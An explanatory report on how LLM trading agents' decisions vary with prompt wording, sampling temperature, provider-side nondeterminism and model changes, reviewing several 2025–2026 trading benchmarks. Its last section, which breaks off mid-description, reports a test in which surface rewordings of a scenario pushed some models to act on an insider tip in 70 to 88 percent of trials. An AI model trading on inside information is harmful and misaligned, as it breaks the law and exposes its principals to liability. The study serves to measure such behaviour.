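# Sensitivity of LLM trading decisions to prompt wording and sampling randomness, and the limits of control through hosted APIs

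## What does an LLM trading decision consist of, and where can it vary?

A large language model (LLM) takes a text and produces a likely continuation of it. Developers, brokers and researchers now connect LLMs to trading accounts. Software sends the model a description of the market and the account, the model returns an action such as buy, hold or sell, and the software carries it out. The part of a trading system that works this way is called an LLM decision module, and its input text is called the prompt. Most modules use a hosted API, which connects them to a model that runs on its provider's machines and serves many customers at once.

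A conventional trading program returns the same order whenever it gets the same inputs, unless its programmer has added randomness. An LLM's decision, however, can change when someone rewords the prompt, when the software sends an identical prompt twice, or when the provider alters the model or the machines behind the API.

### Where language models trade

The best-known public tests of LLM trading are contests. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, in which the startup Nof1 gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, $10,000 of real money each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in autumn 2025. A later edition used US technology stocks. According to a Bloomberg story republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026), eight models lost about a third of their combined capital over four two-week competitions, and only six of the 32 results were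 profitable. According to the same story, financial firms still generally keep a "human in the loop" when real money is at stake.

Robinhood, a retail broker, went further in May 2026 by letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. It warned in the launch notice, *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents* (Robinhood, 2026), that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one and may misinterpret instructions. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, including for tasks other than trading. Robinhood then announced agents inside its own app, with manual approval of each trade switched on by default. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration for Fortune in which a customer chose between GPT-6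 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Customers held over $250 million in agentic accounts by the October earnings call, according to a translation of the call published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

Other firms differ in how much they let agents do. eToro and Public also let customers connect agents, as Roberts noted. Coinbase has done so since June 2026, and the German broker Scalable Capital followed, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Charles Schwab began a pilot in October with a single model that may not move client money, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

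The largest research record comes from a company that runs its own platforms. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents made 7.5 million model calls and about 300,000 transactions, and 16.2 percent of the accounts finished with a profit. From June, the group ran a second fleet that traded mostly with simulated money.

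### One decision from prompt to order

Take a module that trades one invented stock, XYZ, once a day. Before the market opens, a program collects recent prices, a headline and the state of the account, and writes them into a template:

```
You manage a stock portfolio. Decide once per trading day.
Date: 14 October 2026, before the open
Stock: XYZ
Last five closes: 101.20, 102.75, 101.90, 103.40, 104.10
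Headline: XYZ raises its full-year sales forecast
Cash: $6,000.00
Position: 40 shares, average cost $98.50
Answer with one JSON object: "action" (BUY, HOLD or SELL),
"shares" (a whole number), "reason" (one sentence).
```

The model returns:

```
{"action": "BUY", "shares": 20,
 "reason": "The forecast rose and the price trend is up."}
```

Ordinary software then parses the JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. It checks that BUY is an allowed action and that the account has enough cash for twenty shares, and sends the order to the broker. If the order fills at $104.50, the account holds 60 shares at an average cost of $100.50 and $3,910 in cash, and the program writes those figures into the next day's prompt. After a HOLD, that prompt would instead list 40 shares at an average cost of $98.50 and $6,000 in cash. So two runs that differ in one answer receive different inputs from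 the next day on, even though the market is the same.

Published systems add detail to these steps but keep the same loop. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent $100,000 and a list of twenty large US stocks. Every morning the agent receives an overview of all twenty, picks some for closer analysis and then decides whether to increase, decrease or hold each position. The software converts dollar targets into shares at the opening price and sends the decision back for revision if the account lacks the cash. The trading prompt in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) requires a single JSON object that lists sales before purchases, because the orders execute in the sequence listed and the cash could otherwise run out partway through.

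Many LLM trading modules keep no memory between calls. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), the software rebuilds a text summary of cash, quotes and positions every five minutes, and the model has no other record of its earlier actions. Other designs spread one decision over several calls. The agent in *LiveMACE* (2026) must fetch data with tools before deciding, while Tauric Research's *TradingAgents* divides the work among analyst, trader and risk-management roles. Text from one call then enters the prompt of a later one, so two runs can diverge at more points.

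An LLM can make hundreds of decisions about one position, as a real trade from Alpha Arena shows. On 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a prompt with prices and indicators for six cryptocurrencies, $8,308.94 of available cash and one open position. It answered with an order for 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, with a profit target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. Nof1's software placed the trade and included the new position and its exit plan in later prompts. Claude held the position through 443 consecutive calls over almost sixteen hours, any of which could have returned an early exit, until the price reached the target and triggered an automatic sale.

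The software around the model also affects the outcome. Barton and colleagues found that their second fleet picked the third-ranked coin on a list of top gainers 1.75 times as often as the fourth, because the prompt showed only the top three. In one 48-hour window, an error in the order system left 24 of 35 new positions without their intended protective orders, which would not be apparent from a log of the model's answers.

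### How traders score the result

Nof1 also put each account's Sharpe ratio into every prompt. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A portfolio that beats the risk-free rate by 1 percent a month on average, with a monthly standard deviation of 4 percent, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.25. Chen and colleagues prefer the Sortino ratio, which counts only downward swings as risk.

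Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in portfolio value from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak. If an account grows from $100,000 to $120,000, drops to $90,000 and ends at $130,000, its return is 30 percent and its maximum drawdown is 25 percent.

A backtest simulates a strategy on past prices. Most experiments on variation use backtests because a researcher can run the same module many times over identical data, which is impossible in a live market. However, a language model may have seen the outcome in its training data. A 2026 model, for example, already contains information about the crash of March 2020. Chen and colleagues addressed this by testing on prices from March to June 2025, after the training data of the models they tested ended.

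### From scores to an action

A model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "BUY" may be one token, while a price usually takes several. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

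Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all candidate tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before they become probabilities.

Suppose the model is about to write the action in its JSON answer, and the only possible tokens are BUY with a logit of 2.0, HOLD with 1.9 and SELL with 0.5. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 47, 43 and 10 percent. The software draws one at random in those proportions, so two independent runs give the same action only about 41 percent of the time.

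At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 54, 44 and 3 percent (the sum is 101 because of rounding). One token is e^(gap/T) times as likely as another, where gap is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. With a gap of 0.1, BUY is 1.1 times as likely as HOLD at temperature 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at temperature 0.01. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the token with the highest logit every time. This is called greedy decoding, and here it always gives BUY.

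Rewording the prompt, perhaps by moving the headline below the account figures, might raise the logit of HOLD from 1.9 to 2.05 and leave the other two logits unchanged.

| Temperature | Original prompt: BUY / HOLD / SELL | Reworded prompt: BUY / HOLD / SELL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% / 43% / 10% | 44% / 46% / 10% |
| 0.5 | 54% / 44% / 3% | 46% / 51% / 2% |
| 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

At temperature 1, the rewording has little effect, raising the probability of HOLD by less than four percentage points. At temperature 0, it changes the decision from BUY to HOLD on every run. Lowering the temperature to 0 removes sampling randomness but makes the module more sensitive to wording when two actions are nearly tied. If BUY's logit had led by 3 instead of 0.1, neither sampling nor the rewording would have mattered much.

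Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, so k = 2 leaves only BUY and HOLD here. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the original prompt leaves all three actions possible, because BUY and HOLD add up to only 89.5 percent. After the rewording they add up to 90.2 percent, so SELL can no longer occur.

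A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, but not the probabilities. In a simple sampler, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses BUY if it is below 0.470, HOLD if it is from 0.470 to 0.895, and SELL otherwise. With the same seed, it draws the same number, say 0.45, and chooses BUY again. With the reworded prompt, the range for BUY ends at 0.440, so the same 0.45 gives HOLD.

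Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before the answer, and the logits of the action token depend on everything before it. In the bitcoin trade above, Claude went through all six coins before it produced an order. Each token of this text is also sampled, so an early difference in phrasing can lead to a different argument and then a different trade. The probability of BUY is therefore an average over all the texts the model might have written first, and a single set of three logits doesn't describe it.

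### Four sources of variation

Tauric Research warns users that its system's trading performance can vary with the model, the temperature and "other non-deterministic factors". Identifying the specific causes helps because each needs a different test and remedy.

- Wording: the prompt changes in a way that should not matter to the decision, and the output changes anyway. This is prompt sensitivity. Nof1 saw it when its prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, and the models' behaviour became inconsistent until the developers defined the terms.
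- Sampling: the prompt and the probabilities stay the same, but the random draw comes out differently. Nof1 left every model at its default sampling settings, and Barton and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, at which repeats of one scenario often ended in a different trade.
- Numerical differences in serving: the provider's machines compute slightly different logits for the same request, which can reverse a near tie even under greedy decoding. The configuration in *PredictionMarketBench* carries the label "deterministic" at temperature 0.0. That is accurate for the rule that picks the token, but the rule is only as stable as the logits it works on.
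- Changes of model or backend: the provider replaces the model behind a name or alters the system that serves it, or the customer switches models. The effect can be large. Under one prompt in Alpha Arena, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418, as ThinkAdvisor reported.

Nondeterminism means that identical requests can produce different outputs, because of either sampling or numerical differences. An unannounced model change looks the same to a customer who compares this week's answer with last week's, even if each version is consistent by itself. Lowering the temperature affects only sampling, and some providers no longer accept the setting for their newer models.

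Fresh market data are a separate matter because a module should respond to them, but they complicate comparisons. Barton and colleagues report two runs that were identical except that their schedules were fifteen minutes apart. One lost $88 and the other gained $21. To attribute a changed trade to any of the four sources, an experimenter has to freeze the prices, news and account figures, then vary one thing at a time.

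## Do repeated runs of one trading agent make the same trades?

Repeated runs of one trading agent usually don't make the same trades if the model runs behind a hosted API. In the most detailed test so far, researchers ran each model five times at temperature 0 on identical price data. The five runs differed on the day's action on 40 percent of days for the most consistent model and on 96 percent for the least consistent. The spread in profits depended heavily on how the software turned the model's answers into positions. Accounts that could only be all in bitcoin or all in cash had returns 25 to 50 percentage points apart after a year. Agents that spread their money over fifteen stocks mostly had returns within a percentage point or two of each other after a month.

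### Six models and a year of bitcoin

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from late 2025 on the same simple task: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model traded bitcoin once a day in a backtest from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026. The daily prompt contained the last 30 days of prices and trading volume, plus standard indicators calculated from past prices, such as moving averages.

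The model had to answer with one of three actions. BUY put all the available cash into bitcoin, SELL sold all of it, and HOLD left the account as it was. The account could not borrow, bet on a falling price or hold a partial position. Trading cost nothing.

The team ran every model five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.7 through the providers' official APIs, using the same prompt template, data and software each time. The runs cover 60 simulated years of trading and about 22,000 decisions. Every run replayed the same price history, so differences between runs of one model cannot come from the market.

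### Temperature zero left the runs different

Five runs under greedy decoding should match on every day, but each of the six models had at least one split day, when the five runs did not all choose the same action. A dash in the table marks a value that the paper's text does not state.

| Model | Agreement at temperature 0 | Agreement at 0.7 | Split days at 0 | Split days at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
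| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% (36–48% between pairs of runs) | 59.4% (32–41% between pairs) | 95.7% | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.7% or 76.7% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% or 78.0% | 70.9% or 79.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 81.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 87.6% | 39.9% | 40.3% |

Where two figures appear, different passages of the paper disagree. The difference is trivial for Grok, but for Claude it determines whether raising the temperature lowered agreement by eight points or not at all.

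A larger problem is that the team seems to have used two measures under one name in the agreement columns. It describes the figures as pairwise agreement, meaning the share of days on which two given runs chose the same action. Five runs form ten pairs, and on a day when the runs split, at most six pairs can match, which happens when four runs choose one action and the fifth chooses another. GPT-5.2's runs split on 39.9 percent of days at temperature 0, so its average pairwise agreement cannot exceed 60.1 + 0.6 × 39.9, or 84.0 percent, but the reported figure is 88.2 percent. The temperature-0 figures for Grok, Claude and DeepSeek also exceed the maximum calculated this way.

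The numbers fit another measure, the share of the five runs that chose the day's most common action. A four-to-one split scores 80 percent on it. The paper reports 36 to 48 percent agreement between pairs of Gemini 3 Pro runs, and 61.4 percent on what appears to be this second measure, so 61.4 is the figure to compare with GPT-5.2's 88.2 percent. Gemini 3 Pro is still the least repeatable of the six, but by a smaller margin than the pairwise range suggests. If this reading is right, two runs of GPT-5.2 matched on roughly 80 percent of days.

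Repeated runs of a model that nearly always answers HOLD will mostly agree even if each run chooses at random. GPT-5.2 answered HOLD on more than 80 percent of days. Five runs that randomly picked HOLD 80 percent of the time, and BUY and SELL 10 percent each, would score about 80 percent on the second measure. Grok answered HOLD on 55 to 60 percent of days, and random picks in those proportions would score about 65 percent. GPT-5.2 scored about 8 points above chance and Grok about 11. Most of the gap between their scores comes from how often each answered HOLD.

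In *AlphaForgeBench*, setting the temperature to 0 did not make any of the tested models produce the same sequence of decisions in every run over a year of daily trading. The introduction overstates this result by describing the sequences as completely different from run to run. According to the appendix, all five GPT-5.2 runs gave the same answer on 60 percent of days.

### Whether the temperature setting took effect

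GPT-5.2's results were almost the same at both temperatures, with 88.2 and 87.6 percent agreement and 39.9 and 40.3 percent split days. It is odd that temperature made so little difference when the runs disagreed on about two days in five. Most of the variation may have come from the serving system rather than from sampling, or the provider may never have applied the temperature setting. Zhang and colleagues report the temperature they requested but describe no check that each provider used it.

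Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered agreement between DeepSeek runs by 16 points and raised the share of split days from 54 to 86 percent. The DeepSeek result is therefore fair evidence of how the model behaves at temperature 0, while the GPT-5.2 result may only show how the model varies under whatever setting its provider chose.

The team also compared the two temperatures by merging the five runs at each into one series of actions and counting the days on which the two series matched. They matched on 93 percent of days for GPT-5.2, 82 for Claude, 80 for Gemini 3 Flash, 79 for DeepSeek, 74 for Grok and 55 for Gemini 3 Pro. The team interprets the last figure to mean that changing the temperature reverses nearly half of Gemini 3 Pro's decisions. But two single runs of that model at the same temperature matched on fewer than half of the days. A second batch of five runs at temperature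 0 might differ from the first almost as much, and the experiment did not include one.

### Returns ended far apart

The next table gives the range in total return over the year, from the best to the worst of five runs. Some of these ranges also differ between passages.

| Model | Returns at temperature 0 | Returns at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10% to −40% (elsewhere +40% to −40%) | −10% to −30% |
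| Grok 4.1 Fast | −10% to −40% (elsewhere +10% to −40%) | +20% to −40% (elsewhere +10% to −40%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10% to −30% | +10% to −30% |
| GPT-5.2 | +5% to −20% (elsewhere +10% to −20%) | +10% to −15% (elsewhere +10% to −20%) |

One Gemini 3 Pro run at temperature 0 lost nearly 50 percent, while the others stayed near break-even. Gemini 3 Flash's runs started close together and gradually spread out.

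Starting with $10,000, the best GPT-5.2 run at temperature 0 would have finished with about $10,500 and the worst with about $8,000. A customer who ran the agent only once would not have known how much the results could vary.

Lowering the temperature did not reliably narrow the range of results. DeepSeek's range was 50 points at temperature 0 and only 20 at 0.7. Grok's was 30 points at temperature 0 and 60 at 0.7, although another passage in the paper, if correct, would make the two ranges equal. Claude's range was 40 points at both settings, and GPT-5.2's was 25 at both. A range depends only on the best and worst runs, and a single outlier accounted for most of the difference for DeepSeek (one profitable run at temperature 0) and Grok (one run near break-even at 0.7). Five runs are too few to establish whether temperature 0 widens or narrows the spread in general, and they don't support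 lowering the temperature to make profits more predictable.

High agreement between runs did not ensure similar returns. DeepSeek's runs agreed much more at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but their returns were further apart at temperature 0. GPT-5.2 had the highest agreement of all, but its returns still had a 25-point range.

Two runs can give nearly identical answers and still earn different profits, because profit depends on the positions they hold. For example, two runs might give the same answer on 59 days out of 60 and differ only on the first, when one puts all its cash into bitcoin and the other holds its cash. If both answer HOLD from then on, the first run gains or loses with the price of bitcoin and the second earns nothing. Runs can also give different answers without affecting their accounts, as when one answers BUY and the other HOLD while both are already fully invested in bitcoin.

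### Weak points of the bitcoin test

All-or-nothing positions maximize the difference in returns between runs that disagree. When two runs disagree about whether to own bitcoin, one account has everything in it and the other has nothing, so a 10 percent price move separates their returns by 10 percentage points. With a limit of 5 percent of the account per position, the same disagreement would separate them by half a percentage point. The agreement rates do not depend directly on position size, so they are more likely than the returns to apply to other trading systems.

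The absence of trading costs has the opposite effect. Runs differed in how often they bought and sold, and in a real account those that traded more often would have incurred higher fees.

The number of runs matters more for the returns than for the agreement rates, because each of the five runs gives about 365 decisions but only one return, all on the same price path. More repeats would measure the model's own randomness more precisely but would not show how the agent would perform in a different market, as *MemTrial* (2026), a study of portfolio agents with memory, points out. Its three repeats on a portfolio benchmark cost about $14.50 each in calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Daily trading with a large reasoning model costs more, which helps explain why researchers so often stop at three or five runs.

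It is also unclear whether the prompt included the model's current position or earlier actions. The appendix lists only prices and indicators, which were the same in every run. If the prompt held nothing else, every run received the same 365 prompts, and all disagreements between runs occurred on identical inputs. But the paper also describes early differences cascading into later decisions, which could happen only if the prompt included the position or earlier actions. In that case, some of the later disagreements came from different inputs, and the agreement rates would understate how consistently the models respond to identical prompts.

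Several of the inconsistent figures are harmless, such as the appendix's count of seven models above a list of six. The conflicting return ranges are more serious. The return for DeepSeek's best run at temperature 0 is 10 percent in one passage and 40 percent in another. The general result holds with either figure, but the exact ranges deserve little weight.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models are fundamentally unreliable for choosing trades directly and propose having models write trading code instead. That conclusion is broad for a study of one asset over one year with one extreme rule for sizing positions.

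### Smaller differences in a portfolio of stocks

*EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, September 2026) found much smaller differences between runs. Its agents used GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, to manage a portfolio of fifteen large US stocks and cash. Every trading day the agent set a target percentage for each, and the software rebalanced the portfolio at the closing price. Each test lasted one month, and the researchers ran each agent three times.

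The study compared several agent designs. One agent kept a fixed prompt and used tools to fetch prices, search for news and run calculations. Another agent, EvolveTrade, had the same tools, but a second model call rewrote its instructions every five trading days based on its recent trades and results. The table shows the average return over the three runs, with the standard deviation after the ±.

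| Month | Model | Fixed prompt with tools | EvolveTrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 3.30% ± 0.17 | 5.10% ± 0.72 |
| April 2025 | GPT-5-mini | −4.71% ± 0.36 | −6.60% ± 1.19 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 4.86% ± 0.56 | 6.84% ± 0.70 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.24% ± 0.10 | −1.07% ± 0.40 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.29% ± 0.25 | 2.92% ± 0.25 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.73% ± 1.11 | 3.69% ± 1.83 |

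Measuring over a month instead of a year explains only part of the difference from the bitcoin test. If the differences in each month are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of months, so the fixed-prompt agent's 0.1 to 1.1 points a month would become roughly 0.3 to 4 points over a year. The bitcoin test's 25 to 50 points at temperature 0 are ranges of five results. With normally distributed results, such a range averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so these correspond to standard deviations of roughly 11 to 21 points.

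Position sizes probably explain much of the rest. On 24 January 2025, the fixed-prompt agent held an average of 10.7 percent of its account in the chipmaker Nvidia, and EvolveTrade held 2.9 percent. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on the next trading day. This difference in holdings, though large for a single stock, moved the two accounts apart by about 1.3 percentage points. An account entirely in Nvidia would have fallen 17 points behind one entirely in cash. Bitcoin is also more volatile than a basket of large companies, and the two studies used different models, so it is not possible to tell from their results how much each factor contributed.

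Kim and colleagues note that EvolveTrade varied about as much as other agents that rewrite their own instructions. However, its return had a larger standard deviation than the fixed-prompt agent's in five of the six months and an equal one in the sixth. This makes sense because each run writes new instructions based on its own trades and soon follows a different prompt from the other runs. The largest standard deviation in the study, 3.13 points in April 2025, came from another self-revising agent, which rewrote only its trading strategy. All of these standard deviations are rough estimates because each setting had only three runs.

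### Newer models

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated trading runs on models released in 2026. Beta is the return an investor earns from exposure to the market, and alpha is the return from skill. The agents chose among 56 large US stocks after every fifth market close, could hold at most ten, and could leave any share of the account in cash. The software filled orders at the next opening price and charged realistic costs. The agents traded in three separate periods: 2020, 2022, and January to 11 November 2026.

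Wang reran agents with the same model, period and seed in 24 cases, and the total return changed by 5.4 percentage points on average. Eighteen of these reruns used GPT-5.6 Luna and six used Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 54 other pairs of runs with the same model and period but different seeds, the returns differed by 5.2 points on average.

Neither figure isolates randomness in the model. Wang made small changes to the code between the original runs and the 24 reruns. The seed does not control sampling in this benchmark. In half of the runs, the software replaces company names with codes such as S01, and the seed determines which company gets which code, so two seeds give the model slightly different prompts. In the other half, the real names appear and the seed should not affect the prompt. The two averages are nearly equal, which suggests that neither the code changes nor the relabelling was the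 main cause of the differences between runs, but a rerun on frozen code with an identical prompt would be better evidence.

If returns follow a normal distribution, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. This is between the results of the two earlier studies, for agents that made only about 48 decisions per run. The variation is large compared with the differences between models. In 2026, the best model beat the worst by 8.7 points on average, but the worst was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model from 2024. Among the other five models, the gap between best and worst was 5.7 points, about the same as the average gap between two runs of one model. The three Claude models had only one run each in that comparison.

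Barton and colleagues replayed each of their recorded trading situations three times at temperature 0.6. They removed the option to hold, so a model could not raise its agreement across runs by repeatedly doing nothing. The choice of coin and direction changed in 35 percent of cases for Claude Fable 5 and in about 90 to 95 percent for two Qwen 3.7 models.

Models from 2026 also vary between runs when they answer questions about trading. On the 30 questions of *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), a multiple-choice test on algorithmic trading, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.7 percent in a single run but averaged 64.3 percent over ten. On another set of 38 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 26 right in one run and 20 in another. The models do not trade in these tests, so feedback from earlier trades cannot cause the variation.

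### When repeated runs do match

Researchers can get repeatable trading decisions when they control the machines. The trading system in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) runs its model locally at temperature 0, with software that keeps each reply independent of the other requests in its batch. In runs weeks apart, identical prompts produced identical replies in more than 99.8 percent of calls. At that rate, one prompt a day for a year would produce fewer than one differing reply on average. This test was also stricter than the bitcoin test because the whole reply had to match, not only the action.

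A study of Tauric Research's TradingAgents framework tested GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3:30B, both older models by now, on Google's stock from May to July 2025, varying the temperature, seed, top-k and top-p. According to OwnYourAI's *Reproducibility in the TradingAgents Framework*, a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, lower temperature and a fixed seed reduced the variation in returns but did not remove it. Only very restrictive sampling settings made the Qwen3 system repeat itself exactly. A vendor's summary is weak support for exact numbers, but the pattern fits the other experiments. The summary also labels the repeatable configuration's result as cherry-picked. A setup that always produces the same trades shows only one of the results the model could have given under slightly different settings, and that result may be unusually good or bad.

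A repeatable agent is not necessarily accurate. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) covers more than 4,700 reruns of tool-using agents on identical inputs at temperature 0, across three finance tasks. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), which summarises the results, small models (7 to 20 billion parameters) were almost perfectly repeatable but accurate only 20 to 42 percent of the time. Frontier models were 50 to 96 percent repeatable, and their accuracy varied. Across all the models, the study found no detectable correlation between repeatability and accuracy.

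## How much does the wording of the prompt change the decision?

Rewording a prompt can leave an LLM's decision unchanged or almost completely reverse it. Surface edits to an insider-trading scenario raised the rate at which three models released in 2024 and 2025 broke the law from zero to between 70 and 88 percent of trials. Claude and GPT models refused under every wording. In a test of investment advice on seven models available in autumn 2026, three rewordings barely changed how strongly the models responded to a client's attitude to risk.

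A module's trades should change when its owner gives it a new strategy, but not when a developer replaces "maximize profit" with "optimize returns". The edits in this table apply to the prompt for the invented stock XYZ in the first section.

| Edit to the XYZ prompt | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence telling the model to follow price trends | Yes |
| Write "News" instead of "Headline" | No |
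| Move the headline below the account figures | No |
| Ask for a "risk memo" instead of a "committee note" | Arguable |

Only reactions to the edits marked "No" count as prompt sensitivity. The last row is harder to classify because a risk memo normally gives more weight to what could go wrong. Some of the experiments below contain similar edits.

### Following a strategy

LLMs trade differently when given a different strategy. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played all eight traders. Each round, the share paid a dividend of $2.40 or $0.40 with equal probability, or $1.40 on average, and cash earned 5 percent interest. At that rate, a share that pays $1.40 a round forever is worth 1.40 / 0.05, or $28.

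The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the market data, made one agent a value investor and another a momentum trader. For most types of agent it was one or two sentences long. To test the effect of those sentences, Lopez-Lira varied the ratio of the share's price to its value from 0.1 to 3.5, held everything else fixed, and asked each type of agent for repeated decisions. Value investors tended to buy when the price was below the value and sell when it was above. Momentum traders reacted less to the ratio and more to recent price trends.

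The system prompt for the "optimistic" agents put the probability of the high dividend at 80 to 90 percent, although the market data in the same request put it at 50 percent. An agent that believed the system prompt would value the share at $40 to $44 instead of $28. Lopez-Lira ran two markets in which two of the eight agents were optimists and none were pessimists. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds when it started at $56. The optimists may explain part of that difference.

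Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and that they aim to comply with the prompt rather than to maximize profit. The evidence is descriptive, mostly charts of orders, valuations and prices, and comes from a single model. The finding still suggests a risk for markets as well as for account holders, because many agents with similar prompts on similar models could buy or sell together.

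Newer models also respond strongly to a client's stated willingness to take risks. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven models what share of their savings 800 real US households should hold in stocks. Each household had answered the same four-level question about its willingness to take risks in 2007 and again in 2009. The researchers sent each model two prompts per household that differed only in that answer. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

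A response that large may not be desirable. In the full survey panel, 41 percent of households chose a different answer after two years, and part of that change was probably noise rather than a new attitude to risk. A model that follows the client's answer closely passes that noise on to the portfolio.

### Fifteen ways to ask about the European Central Bank

Testing whether a paraphrase matters is harder than testing whether a new strategy does, because the expected effect is zero and sampling randomness can look like an effect. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (Collodel, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Collodel wanted to predict how strongly interest rates would move after European Central Bank (ECB) press conferences. He gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the transcript of each conference and had it invent 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, psychological biases and styles of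 analysis. The model then forecast three-month, two-year and ten-year interest rates for each trader. Collodel measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts. Across 293 conferences, this measure had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.53 with how widely actual rates ranged the next day.

To test the wording, Collodel wrote fifteen variations of the prompt and ran them on 30 randomly selected conferences. Ten were minor:

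- Seven replaced a phrase with a near-synonym, such as "investment choice" for "trading decision", "certainty level" for "confidence score" or "policy meeting" for "press conference".
- Two changed the order of a list. One put the risk levels as low, medium, high instead of high, medium, low, and the other moved a different bias to the front of the list of biases.
- One asked for a "structured table format" instead of a Markdown table, which uses plain-text symbols to mark rows and columns.

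The other five, which Collodel calls "medium", kept the same framework but changed the language substantially. One adopted a formal academic style, another emphasized the traders' psychology, and a third described the traders as conservative, moderate or aggressive.

The result is a reliability coefficient for each maturity:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}$$

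The first variance, σ²_between, measures how much disagreement differs between conferences after averaging over the fifteen wordings. The second, σ²_wording, measures how much it differs between wordings for the same conference. A coefficient near 1 means the wording hardly matters compared with what the ECB said. A coefficient of 0.5 means the measure varies as much between wordings as it does between conferences.

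The coefficients were 0.655 for the three-month rate, 0.595 for the two-year rate and 0.548 for the ten-year rate. On the conventional scale that Collodel uses, the first is good and the others are fair. For the ten-year rate, the standard deviation between wordings was about 91 percent of the standard deviation between conferences, so the results look less reassuring than Collodel says they are.

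However, Collodel ran each wording only once per conference, at temperature 1, and warns that the wording variance therefore includes sampling noise. This makes the coefficients approximate lower bounds. When Collodel ran the original prompt ten times on each conference, the reliability of a single run was 0.1 to 0.5, lower than the reliability across different wordings. Rewording and resampling a prompt cannot really give steadier results than resampling alone, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable (one covers 30 conferences and the other 293). Still, sampling could have caused all the variation. Several runs per wording would have helped to separate the two effects, and a later section covers this statistical problem.

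Larger changes had clearer effects. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave reliabilities of 0.41 to 0.50 across the three models, lower than for rewording, although these too come from single runs. In another experiment, a second model rewrote the prompt to make the simulated disagreement match the market better. The original wording had an average correlation of 0.47 on conferences the second model had not used for its revisions. A version stating that the spread of forecasts must reflect the ambiguity of the transcript had a correlation of 0.57. The next version added numerical targets for the spread, and the correlation fell to 0.37. Both revisions changed what the prompt asked for, so they count as changes of strategy, not paraphrases.

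The test measured how widely simulated forecasts differed and involved no trades. The prompt's wording could change that spread without changing the direction of any forecast.

### Insider trading in 36 versions

Wording changes trading decisions most in a scenario where a model manages a portfolio for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague gives it a tip about an unannounced merger and mentions that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered trading on inside information. The model then decides whether to buy the stock, which would be illegal.

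Testers wrote 36 altered versions of this scenario and ran each one 300 times on seven models at temperature 0.7. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B, all from 2025. Some versions changed the names of the AI agent, the manager, the company or the stock. Others changed sentence structure, wording, punctuation or formatting, and some rewrote the whole scenario but kept the dilemma.

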